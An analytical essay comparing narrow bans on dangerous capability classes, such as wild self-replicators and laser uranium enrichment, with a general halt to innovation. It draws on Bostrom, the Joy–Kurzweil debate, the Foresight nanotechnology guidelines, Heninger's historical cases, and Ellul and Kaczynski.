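# Targeted bans on dangerous technologies versus a general halt to innovation

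## What separates a targeted ban from a general halt

A targeted ban forbids the development of one defined class of capability and leaves other development free. A general halt stops all technological development. Both respond to the worry that some inventions could do more harm than any society could absorb. The two policies are very different as defined, but they may not stay different in practice. An authority might keep its list of forbidden technologies short for centuries, or it might lengthen the list every year until hardly anything new was legal.

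In each of two hypothetical worlds, a single authority sets rules that hold everywhere. The first authority bans self-replicating weapons, such as a virus engineered to spread or a machine that builds copies of itself from materials it finds in the wild, and little else. A chemist there can try an idea for a better battery without asking permission. The second authority allows no new technology. People keep the medicines, aircraft and software they had when the freeze began, but nobody may look for a new antibiotic, even after bacteria evolve resistance to all the existing ones.

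A targeted ban can grow into a general halt without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose an authority finds that it cannot enforce its ban while anyone can buy equipment for assembling genomes, so it restricts the equipment. If people then build the equipment at home from ordinary laboratory parts, it restricts the parts too. Each step is reasonable given the one before. This widening of a ban beyond the class it first covered is called *scope expansion*, and whether it continues or gradually stops is largely an empirical question.

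### A world with one authority

The thought experiment deliberately gives the authority worldwide reach. If one country can refuse a ban, its laboratories can develop the banned technology, and the argument shifts from the scope of the ban to holdouts. The usual word for an arrangement without holdouts is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level".

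Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, to use Bostrom's examples. Banning a technology falls naturally under control of the domain. But a ban can also protect the agency's supremacy, since a singleton has reason to suppress any invention that might help a challenger, even one that endangers nobody else.

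A world government is one kind of singleton, unless independent space colonies lie within reach of Earth. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enough people follow and enforce on one another. It could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom warns against picturing a large human bureaucracy, with its rigidity, inefficiency and "tendency to micro-manage and to expand its own powers". Some possible singletons would have those traits, but others might not.

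The history of ministries is not a reliable guide to how a targeted ban would fare under a singleton, or sole authority, because a singleton need not behave like a ministry. Bostrom's definition allows for a superintelligent enforcer that guarantees security and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. It gives no reason to expect this kind of singleton rather than one that behaves like a ministry, however, and a mistake would be hard to undo. When a single state stagnates today, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and foreign inventions filter in. Bostrom points out that these correctives would not operate in a bad singleton, which might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

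### The completion conjecture and permanent stagnation

How much a general halt would stop depends on what counts as technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defines it as all instrumentally useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes tractors and machine guns, but also language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. Under this definition, closing every laboratory would not halt technology if people kept improving methods such as accounting.

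The same essay contains the *technological completion conjecture*, which states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Because of the word "effectively", a worldwide freeze would count as ceasing even if a few hobbyists kept tinkering in secret, but closing down one line of research would not, as long as general scientific work carried on.

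Bostrom takes the idea seriously because he thinks the direction of research affects when a capability arrives more than whether it does. A neglected capability may still arrive by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough to develop it.

Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some physically possible capability could not be obtained even with indefinitely long effort, or if some important capability within reach were never developed even though research continued. A targeted ban that permanently prevented an important basic capability would be an example of the second case, so anyone who hopes for permanent targeted bans has to hope that the conjecture has exceptions. Critics of such bans have built a dilemma on this. A temporary ban needs no exception, because the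 conjecture has no timetable. A ban on using a capability needs none either, because, as Bostrom says, obtaining a capability does not imply that anybody will use it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers *relinquishment*, which means deliberately giving up a line of research or development, and finds general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". Stopping all development would require nearly all inventive activity everywhere to end, which he thinks is unrealistic. He adds that such a halt, if achieved, would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. If development effectively ceased, humanity would stop short of *technological maturity*, the point at which it has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. A future in which humanity survives but never reaches that point is called *permanent stagnation*.

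A permanent halt to innovation would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though people would go on living. He includes both extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's potential to realise value. Under permanent stagnation, later generations would never have the cures, knowledge and ways of life that the missing technology would have made possible. This conclusion depends on a view about value. Somebody who thinks present technology already allows nearly everything worth having could call permanent stagnation a serious loss but not an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends just as much on the halt being permanent, since a freeze that people can end after thirty years is probably a much smaller loss. But if a targeted ban did become an irreversible halt, then by Bostrom's definition the authority would have caused one existential catastrophe while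 trying to prevent another.

### How wide a prohibition can be

Restrictions on technology can range from forbidding one act to forbidding all development, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others sort relinquishment into levels along that range. Recent AI law suggests how to divide the narrower bans further. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 127 prohibitions by what they target, drawing on the rules of twenty jurisdictions that include the European Union but not the United States or China.

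A *use prohibition* targets a particular application, whatever else the system can do. The EU's AI Act restricts real-time remote biometric identification, the use of faces or other bodily traits to pick people out of a live feed, but similar matching software may still unlock a phone. A *capability prohibition* targets what a system can do, regardless of its owner's intentions. One of Dubai's AI principles, listed in the UN telecommunications agency ITU's *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, is that AI systems "should not be able to autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". An *outcome prohibition* targets a harmful result, regardless of the system's design or intended use. For example, a law might penalise any company whose AI system blacks out a city.

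An authority can enforce a capability ban by testing a system before its release, but it has to enforce a use ban by policing conduct and an outcome ban through incident reports and liability after the harm has happened. Legislators have mostly targeted uses. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the prohibitions specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect. A ban on superintelligence would presumably need such a threshold, so it would require the kind of rule with which these governments have the least experience.

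Waiting to punish misuse is tolerable for most technologies, but not for the most dangerous ones. Bostrom attributes this to the "apocalyptic residual", the small number of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If a weapon is destructive enough, deterrence fails against such people even when every one of them is certain to be caught. This is the main reason for an authority to target the capability itself instead of its outcomes and uses.

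A targeted ban prohibits a *capability class*, a set of technologies grouped by what they can do, whatever their design. A ban on technologies that can replicate in the wild would cover both viruses and machines. There are precedents for prohibiting a whole class. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the regimes against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which all rest on the claim that certain risks call for prohibition rather than careful management.

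Nuclear technology can illustrate the full range of restrictions, and Bostrom gives two examples. He would discourage research into separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because making weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant would remove a barrier to proliferation, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and asks whether the US government could have responded by banning all nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities, which would have forced university physics departments to close.

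| Scope of the rule | Nuclear illustration | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| One use | Setting off a nuclear explosive | Reactors, research, even building the device |
| One harmful outcome | Spreading radioactive material over a town, by whatever cause | Any activity that keeps its material contained |
| One capability | Making weapons-grade uranium in a small, cheap plant, with lasers or otherwise | Conventional reactors and most of physics |
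| One field | All nuclear physics outside secure government facilities | The other sciences |
| All development | Any new technology, nuclear or not | Only what already exists |

A targeted ban covers one capability. It differs from a prohibition on a use or an outcome, which still allows development, and from a field-wide ban, which stops the harmless work in a subject along with the dangerous work.

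The scale measures what a rule explicitly prohibits, which is only a rough guide to how much activity the rule prevents. An outcome prohibition with ruinous penalties could scare companies out of an entire industry. A ban on one capability could also have very broad effects if the capability is something like general intelligence. Drafters can also describe the same danger in different ways. Schwab and colleagues found four formulations of the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Emirati ethics documents rule out autonomous harm and deception, and an assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes an obligation not to proceed.

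The choice between a targeted ban and a general halt depends partly on how precisely anyone can describe the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about "red lines" for AI that does AI research, meaning thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. One participant remarked that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the abstract risk that motivated it. The interviews also raised the problem of defining self-improvement, since ordinary compiler optimisation (automatic tuning that makes programs run faster) might qualify. A drafter can therefore write a precise rule that may miss the danger or a broad one that also restricts harmless work. An authority reacting to a recent scare might well prefer the broad rule.

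### Dual-use research and enabling technologies

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A study of which mutations let a bird flu virus spread between mammals helps health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but an attacker could also learn from it which mutations to make. Biologists and their funders have long worked on this problem. The Fink Report, a US National Academies study, set out their framework for "dual-use research of concern", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes as the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern capabilities that could cause mass harm.

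An *enabling technology* is one that developers need before they can build something else. One example is the DNA synthesis machine, which assembles genetic sequences to order. Vaccine researchers depend on synthetic DNA, and so would anyone building a pathogen from scratch. Bostrom advises thinking twice before speeding up the development of these machines. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could offer synthesis as a service, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine. This is much milder than a ban, but it would affect every biologist who orders DNA, almost none of whom are building weapons.

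The same technology can be both dual-use and enabling. The authority then has to distinguish the purposes that one result might serve and also decide how many steps before the weapon to intervene. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which are harmful, and he suggests picturing elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags out others.

A dangerous AI capability may not be a separate technology that developers can choose not to build. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines guarantees about what future AI systems will be able to do, makes this point about capabilities that could give their owner a decisive strategic advantage. These may emerge as a by-product when systems become more capable in general, and developers would then have to actively remove or suppress them.

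A targeted ban might spread beyond its target in three ways. First, the authority may be unable to suppress the dangerous technology without also restricting those that lead to it or arrive along with it. Second, catching violators may require so much surveillance and restriction of ordinary research that lawful work becomes impossible in practice too. Third, whoever runs the ban may add to the list of banned technologies after every alarm and never have a good enough reason to take anything off.

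## The case for banning only the dangerous classes

Defenders of targeted bans have to show that an authority can ban a dangerous capability without banning much else, and that the ban would be enough to keep people safe. Much of their case goes back to an exchange in 2000 between the technologists Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil, who agreed about the dangers but not about how much research to give up.

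### Joy, Kurzweil and the level of relinquishment

Joy (2000), a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, opened the exchange with *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. He singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A single engineered microbe or machine could then become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also thought far more people would be able to obtain these technologies than the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes, but a small group might need only knowledge to use the new technologies.

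Joy considered other responses before he settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose books had popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a defensive "immune system" of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators, but Joy feared that it could also attack the biosphere.

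Joy never specified how much knowledge this meant. He wrote about three whole fields, yet he described his main worry about genetic engineering as a narrow one, that it would give somebody the power to create a plague. He thought golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A, was probably good if its developers took proper care.

The precedent Joy most admired was also narrow. The United States stopped developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy says it reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Such a ban is relatively easy to keep, because a country that expects to lose by developing the weapon has little reason to cheat. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons too would help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". That hope might alarm anyone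 worried about scope expansion, since an authority with such a habit might go on to ban technologies other than weapons.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that he shared Joy's fears and had helped inspire some of them. He thought relinquishment "at the right level" was a responsible answer to real dangers, and that the dispute was over which level was right. At the broadest level, people would renounce all technology, as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had demanded. At a middle level, they would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil favoured a third level, "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous capabilities but continue other work in the field.

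He argued that a general halt to innovation was neither desirable nor feasible. Most people a few centuries ago had short lives full of disease and poverty, many people still do, and cancer patients are waiting for treatments that do not exist yet. He added that any company or nation that stopped advancing would commit economic suicide.

His objections to giving up a whole field were more practical. He wrote that nanotechnology results from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology. Many projects pursue it for different reasons, so there is no central programme to close. A field-wide ban would also drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

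Only some of these objections would still apply in a world with a single authority. A ban would be economic suicide only if rivals kept going, and under a worldwide ban there would be none. The objection about miniaturisation would still apply, because even a world government would have to decide whether a chemist who makes smaller catalysts is doing nanotechnology.

The argument that bans drive work underground is harder to assess, since it seems to count against fine-grained bans as well. If the authority forbids only machines that replicate in the wild, only outlaws will build them. Kurzweil's best answer is that a narrow ban lets many people keep working legally in the surrounding field, where they can recognise violations and design defences against them. He came close to saying this when he warned in a *CIO Magazine* article, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment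 of nanotechnology*, that pursuing broad relinquishment would distract people from the vital work of developing defensive technologies and legal standards.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He granted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that this strengthened his case, since people would respond far more vigorously to a replicator that did. This argument seems too quick, because programmers improved their defences by letting attacks succeed and then repairing the damage, and nobody could learn that way from a replicator that killed most of its victims in the first outbreak.

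Kurzweil did not expect the narrow ban to work alone, so he also wanted regulatory oversight, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. Even a narrow ban can therefore require enforcement that affects many people who have never worked with replicators.

Joy's and Kurzweil's views moved closer over the next five years. In May 2000 Joy took part in a workshop on safety guidelines for nanotechnology and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. In his reply five months later, Kurzweil used those guidelines as his example of relinquishment at the right level. In October 2005 they published a joint article in the *New York Times* objecting to the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The Foresight Institute reported at the time that they called for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications,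 and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

Kurzweil and Joy had both shifted their positions. Kurzweil was now asking scientists to restrict a piece of knowledge, and Joy was asking for a rapid defence programme, which he had dismissed in 2000 as unachievable in time and probably as dangerous as the threat. But a pandemic virus that had already killed tens of millions of people is about the easiest case for restriction, so we cannot infer from their agreement what either would have said about research whose dangers were still speculative. The restriction they wanted was also on publication, which is much less severe than a ban on development.

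### Removing one property and keeping the field

The guidelines that Joy and Kurzweil both supported came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started in the 1980s to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing that would build products to an exact molecular design. After a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, the institute released the guidelines in June 2000 with this central rule: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

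The rule covers a type of capability, so it applies whatever the machine's size, material or purpose. A company would be allowed to fill a sealed factory with machines that copy themselves using purified chemicals, but not to build a machine that could copy itself using soil and sunlight.

Such a ban might sacrifice very little, because most of the technology's benefits do not require the forbidden property. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the example of a medical device that works inside the body. A factory can make the device and a doctor can inject it, so it does not need to reproduce. Leaving out the machinery for reproduction also makes the device smaller, simpler and better at its job.

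Ralph Merkle, one of the participants at Monterey, had already worked out a design that would keep replication under control. Most earlier proposals for self-replicating machines put a complete set of plans inside the machine, as nature does with living things. Merkle's *broadcast architecture* takes the plans out:

1. The designers divide the replicator into a computer and a constructor. The computer can be an ordinary large machine under human control. The constructor is a microscopic device with an arm and tools but no plans of its own.
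2. The computer reads the plan for a product and turns it into a long series of very simple instructions.
3. It broadcasts the instructions one at a time, for instance as pulses of pressure, to a large number of constructors.
4. Every constructor carries out each instruction as it arrives. The finished product may be another constructor, so the population can grow for as long as the operators broadcast the plan for making constructors.
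5. When the broadcast stops, so does the work. A constructor that escapes from the factory has no plan to follow and cannot work one out.

Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders" because they can barely receive and interpret a typical instruction, such as to move the arm one nanometre to the left. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the phrase.

Freitas and Merkle claim three advantages for the design. The replicating part is smaller and simpler, operators can quickly redirect it to build something new, and it is "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot function by itself. The first two would appeal even to a manufacturer who cared nothing about safety, and a ban is much easier to enforce when the permitted design is also the cheaper one.

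The Foresight guidelines suggested further safeguards. Designers could make a machine depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or program it to stop working on a certain date. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, which would prevent the machine from evolving.

This approach suits biology less well. Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, and he counted this as one way nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology. Freitas and Merkle point out that living cells already use a version of this architecture. A cell's nucleus sends out instructions in messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes follow those instructions to make proteins.

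A ribosome outside the cell, like one of Merkle's constructors, can't build anything without instructions from elsewhere. But a cell carries its own genome, so nobody can keep a bacterium's instructions on a secure server and send them out line by line. Kurzweil thought that engineers might eventually replace DNA with codes they could control in this way. Until they do, the neatest model of a targeted ban does not fit engineered pathogens, which both he and Joy expected to arrive before dangerous nanomachines.

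Even in nanotechnology, Jacobstein (2006) accepted in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, turn safe systems into ones that spread in the wild. The 2000 guidelines had already tried to guard against this by recommending that the means of developing molecular manufacturing go, where possible, only to responsible people who had agreed to the rules. They left the end products open to everybody unless access would threaten global security. The model narrow ban therefore included a restriction on an enabling technology from the beginning.

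Later versions of the guidelines offer a small test of whether such a rule keeps its original scope. In 2004 the Foresight Institute went further and advised designers of molecular manufacturing systems to use no self-replicating machines at all, except in approved and controlled circumstances. The reason for this apparent expansion was a technical finding. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories of specialised tools could do the manufacturing more simply and efficiently without replicators. In the same version, the institute said that access to non-replicating systems and their products should be unrestricted unless they posed a specific risk.

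In the 2006 draft, Jacobstein focused on *autonomous replicators*, machines that contain both the tools and the instructions to copy themselves. He allowed for non-autonomous replicating systems, which might be useful in medicine and environmental monitoring. The forbidden class had expanded in the previous revision, and its boundary was now clearer.

This is weak evidence about what an authority would do. The guidelines were voluntary, researchers scored their own compliance, and the forbidden machines did not exist, so nobody had to give up a product or a salary. The drafters were also nanotechnology enthusiasts who had good reason to keep the rules short. Legislators showed less interest. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of possible standards for self-replicating machines, but according to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a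 study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

The Foresight drafters had in mind a better precedent for a rule that stays narrow: the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Officials gradually relaxed them as experience accumulated, and privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to. Because the guidelines governed work that scientists were already doing, the decision to relax them had real consequences.

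The Foresight drafters had doubts about whether a narrow ban would be enough. They observed that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it, and they declined to endorse a treaty. A single authority would remove the problem of countries that refuse to sign, but not the problem of secret laboratories. A 99.99 per cent success rate would be excellent against most crimes, but it might not be enough against a machine that can multiply without limit unless people also had a defence ready for the remaining cases.

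### Buying time for defences

Bostrom connects limited bans with defence more systematically. He calls general relinquishment a "non-starter", but he thinks it can make sense to forgo especially dangerous lines of research. His example is the laser separation of uranium isotopes. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium became harder and more expensive.

Since people cannot easily unlearn a technique, he proposes *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of existential catastrophe, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. He would have researchers avoid biological weapons and any form of climate engineering that would let one person drastically alter the Earth's climate. He would give extra support to monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret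 weapons programmes.

A targeted ban can be worth having even if it is temporary and people will eventually develop every technology they can. Suppose that a dangerous technology would arrive in ten years and an adequate defence against it in twenty. A ban that holds for the next fifteen years would fail by the ordinary standard, because somebody would eventually develop the technology, but it would cut the period of exposure from ten years to at most five. If the ban delays the original date by the full fifteen years, the technology would arrive in twenty-five years, after the defence.

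Laser separation of uranium is close to an ideal target for a ban, because the harm is specific and people would give up very little. Existing enrichment plants could keep supplying reactors, and surgeons and telephone companies could keep using their lasers. It is less clear how many other dangerous technologies are like this. The example would be much less persuasive if the same research were also the most promising route to a cure for cancer.

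Bostrom also imagines a contrasting history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, so there is no scarce ingredient to control. The government could close the physics departments, but the displaced students and professors would wonder what the secret was, and some of them would work it out. Even a ban much wider than a narrow one would fail there. The success of a narrow ban depends on whether the dangerous thing is hard to make, which is a fact of nature that the ban's drafters cannot change.

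Bostrom therefore makes a better case that targeted bans are sensible than that they are sufficient. He expects specific interventions to give partial protection against a limited set of dangers. Buying time does not help for long if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction keeps its advantage over defence even at technological maturity. In those cases the ban would have to last indefinitely. Bostrom thinks a general ability to survive such inventions would require far stronger policing and global governance than the world has now.

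### Industries that stopped while others carried on

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published in 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger made a historical argument for targeted bans. He was responding to commentators who thought that a lasting stop to AI would lead to stagnation, or that enforcing one would take a worldwide police state. His argument does not depend on well-drafted bans or favorable physics.

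Heninger thinks that a ban on advanced AI could turn out much like the halt in building nuclear power plants in the United States, where no new plant was both started and completed in the forty-five years after 1978. Regulation made new plants uneconomical, which probably slowed economic growth somewhat, but other industries went on innovating. He suggests that somebody told in 1978 about the coming halt might well have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government.

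Heninger's explanation is that innovation is fragile and concentrated. Most of the new ideas in an industry come from one or a few cities where skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit happen to coincide. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not re-form in another country. Copying an existing technology is far easier than inventing one, because the designs are available and the benefits are obvious. He concludes that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, which suggests that a ban should come early.

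One of Heninger's cases shows a limit to this reasoning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Heninger notes that these vaccines were less effective, and infers that the best medical research had stayed in the West. That is reassuring if the worry is losing an industry to a competitor, but much less so if the worry is a weapon, since even a second-rate pandemic virus might do serious harm.

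He supports the argument with a list of technologies that people have resisted or abandoned, but the entries vary greatly in quality. A case should count as a precedent for a targeted ban only if a restriction was aimed at the technology and somebody would otherwise have developed it. If hardly anyone wanted the technology, its absence is not evidence that bans work.

| Entry | What held it back | Value as a precedent |
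|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A treaty against development and a strong taboo | A real ban on a capability class, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| Genetic modification of people | Legal and professional prohibition | A real ban, with one known breach and an arrest |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Heavy regulation | A real restriction on one method, with clear demand |
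| Nuclear weapons | Treaties limiting their spread and testing | Mixed, since several states developed them anyway |
| Nuclear power | Regulation and high costs | A stalled industry, without a formal ban |
| Geoengineering | Opposition from scientists and activists | An informal restraint, with no explicit prohibition |
| Nuclear explosives for construction and spaceflight | Weak demand, public unease and limits on explosions | Poor, because the causes are hard to separate |
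| Cloned soldiers | No known attempt | Poor, because there is little sign of demand |
| China's Ming treasure fleets | One government's decision | Shows that a country can stop alone while others continue |
| Inventions lost when Bell Labs declined | The break-up of the American telephone monopoly | Not a ban, and nobody knows what was lost |

The genetic modification of people is perhaps the closest match to what Kurzweil had in mind. The objection is to changes that children would inherit, and doctors can still use gene editing to treat sickle-cell disease. The ban was not perfect, since one researcher in China produced gene-edited babies before the authorities arrested him. But it has stayed fairly narrow while the rest of genetics has advanced very quickly.

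Biological weapons are the most important case for anyone worried about catastrophe, but the evidence from them is mixed. Medicine and microbiology did not stop when these weapons were banned, which is good evidence that a ban on one capability can leave a science free. The case is much poorer evidence that a ban will stop the capability itself. No country openly has a biological weapons programme today, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty against these weapons and then continued to develop them.

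Several entries should probably come off the list. Cloned soldiers would take about twenty years to grow up, and a state could recruit adults instead. Plant breeders have used radiation to produce many new crop varieties, and some still do, but Heninger lists this practice, "atomic gardening", among ideas that people proposed and did not develop. He acknowledges that other cases are doubtful, and wonders whether colonialism, which the end of the Ming voyages may have delayed by about fifty years, counts as a technology.

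The shorter list that remains still supports Heninger's main claim. Governments and professions have held back particular technologies for decades without a police state or a halt to other industries. He thinks successful bans take a concerted effort, which most technologies never face because they are not frightening enough.

The list also complicates Kurzweil's position. Kurzweil thought that giving up an entire field was untenable, but the United States came fairly close to giving up nuclear power for a generation. That restraint was much wider than a ban on one dangerous type of reactor, yet it did not spread to the whole economy. So a restriction can widen and still stop at the edge of an industry. This eases the worry that targeted bans will grow into a general halt, but the industry may still lose everything useful along with the part that people feared.

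### What fifty years can show

Heninger's evidence comes mostly from restraints that have lasted about fifty years. He considers it useful for judging a hundred-year pause but much less useful for judging a thousand-year one. If a ban has the same probability *h* of collapsing each year, it survives for *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*, which shrinks as *T* grows.

A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and a ban with a 0.1 per cent annual chance of collapse has a 95 per cent chance. Knowing that a ban has lasted fifty years therefore does little to tell us which kind it is. But over a thousand years, the second ban still has a 37 per cent chance of surviving, while the first has about one chance in 23,000.

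These bans are not independent of one another, which limits what we can learn from looking at several together. Most date from the same half-century and relied on the same few powerful states. The list also includes only technologies that people did resist, so it leaves out restraints that failed early. The chance that a ban collapses could also change over time, falling as the taboo becomes part of ordinary morality or rising as better equipment makes the banned technology easier to build.

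Matthew Barnett, one of the commentators Heninger was answering, accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for fifty years but thought a thousand-year pause would need something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer. He argues that an institution survives by persuading each new generation that it is worth keeping, and that a police state will not maintain itself if even the elite stop believing in it. In his view, a less forceful institution that people believe in is more likely to last.

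If he is right, a ban's narrowness helps it last. Later generations would give up almost nothing by renewing a ban on self-replicating weapons, but under a freeze on all new medicine they would have a reason to revolt every time somebody fell ill. However, a successful ban also prevents the events that would show why it is needed. People who have never seen an engineered plague may come to think that the danger was exaggerated, and they would need some other reason to keep even a ban that barely restricts them.

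## The case that dangerous and useful technology cannot be separated

Some writers think that useful and dangerous technologies form one system, so a world authority has to accept all of it or stop all of it. This contradicts the assumption behind every proposal for a narrow ban, which is that people can give up a dangerous capability and keep the technology around it. If these writers are right, careful drafting cannot keep a targeted ban narrow.

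### Ellul and Kaczynski on technology as one system

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul developed this view in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The book is about *technique*, his term for every method that people arrive at by reason and adopt because it is efficient. Machines are techniques in this sense, and so are assembly lines, filing systems and ways of training soldiers.

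Ellul argued that techniques depend on one another so closely that nobody can change one without changing many more. A factory that buys faster machines also needs new work schedules, retrained staff and advertising to sell the extra goods. He believed the system kept growing, whatever people thought of the results, because each improvement created new problems to solve and made further improvements possible. He therefore thought it an illusion that society could suppress the bad side of technique and keep the good.

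One of Ellul's examples applies directly to bans. A police force that wants to be sure of catching every criminal has to supervise everybody, so people who want the protection get the supervision too. Ellul also thought researchers had to develop the atomic bomb before they could reach nuclear power, but this example is weaker because the first reactor ran in 1942, before anyone had built a bomb. The reactor was part of the bomb project, but they were connected because of the war rather than the physics. An authority that had abolished war might be able to break such a connection.

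The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* notes that many critics have complained of Ellul's "angsty fatalism". If technique grew regardless of what people decide, as that fatalism implies, a general halt would be as impossible as a narrow ban.

Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs and wanted to end the whole industrial system, brought this view to a much larger audience. His *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) called modern technology "a unified system in which all parts are dependent on one another" and concluded that nobody could discard the bad parts and keep the good ones.

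He illustrated this with medicine. Medical science cannot progress without progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Advanced treatments also require expensive equipment, which only a rich and technologically progressive society can supply. Anyone who wants much progress in medicine therefore has to accept the whole system that makes it possible.

The example of medicine's reliance on chemistry shows that useful technology depends on other technology, but not that it depends on dangerous technology, since a hospital needs chemists but not nerve gas. To prove that the two cannot be separated, Kaczynski would have to show that a society with good chemists cannot stop some of them from making nerve gas. That is a claim about enforcement, which the example does not establish. The example does count against banning a whole field, since a government that closed its chemistry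 departments would soon hold back its hospitals.

Kaczynski's wording also suggests that he had in mind a much less specific kind of harm than an engineered plague. In the passage from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he explains why nobody can reform industrial society "in favor of freedom". The harms that most concerned him, such as indignity and unfulfilling lives, are spread across all of industrial life, and quite plausibly no one can remove them by banning a particular invention.

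Even when a useful technology depends on a dangerous one, people may find a replacement for the dangerous one. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that a computer needs switching components, but these can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary. But substitution also helps people evade bans. Sandberg mentions designer drugs, which chemists create to fall outside the legal definitions, and a newer way of making fentanyl. Banning one method therefore does less harm, but also less good, when there are more ways to reach the same result.

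### Where Kurzweil and Kaczynski part

Kurzweil quoted the medicine passage in his reply to Joy, attributing it to "one observer" before naming Kaczynski. The quotation left out the words about freedom, which made the passage fit a debate about catastrophic risk better. Kurzweil then said that Kaczynski was right about the "deeply entangled nature of the benefits and risks of technology", but that they disagreed about the balance between the benefits and the risks.

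On this account, Kaczynski and Kurzweil share the premise that dangerous and useful technology cannot be separated, but they weigh the results differently. Kaczynski admitted that industry had greatly lengthened lives in "advanced" countries, but he thought the damage to society, human dignity and nature was worse, so he wanted to give up everything. Kurzweil wanted to continue because he thought the benefits were larger.

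Kurzweil also wanted researchers to give up machines that replicate in a natural environment, so this can't be the whole disagreement. If, as in the premise he quoted, nobody can remove a technology's bad parts and keep the good ones, that ban should fail like any other. He must therefore have accepted a weaker premise. He seems to have believed that nobody can separate the benefits of a whole field from its risks, such as nanotechnology's medicines from its dangers, but that designers can still leave out particular capabilities. His evidence is Merkle's constructors, which cannot copy themselves without instructions from outside.

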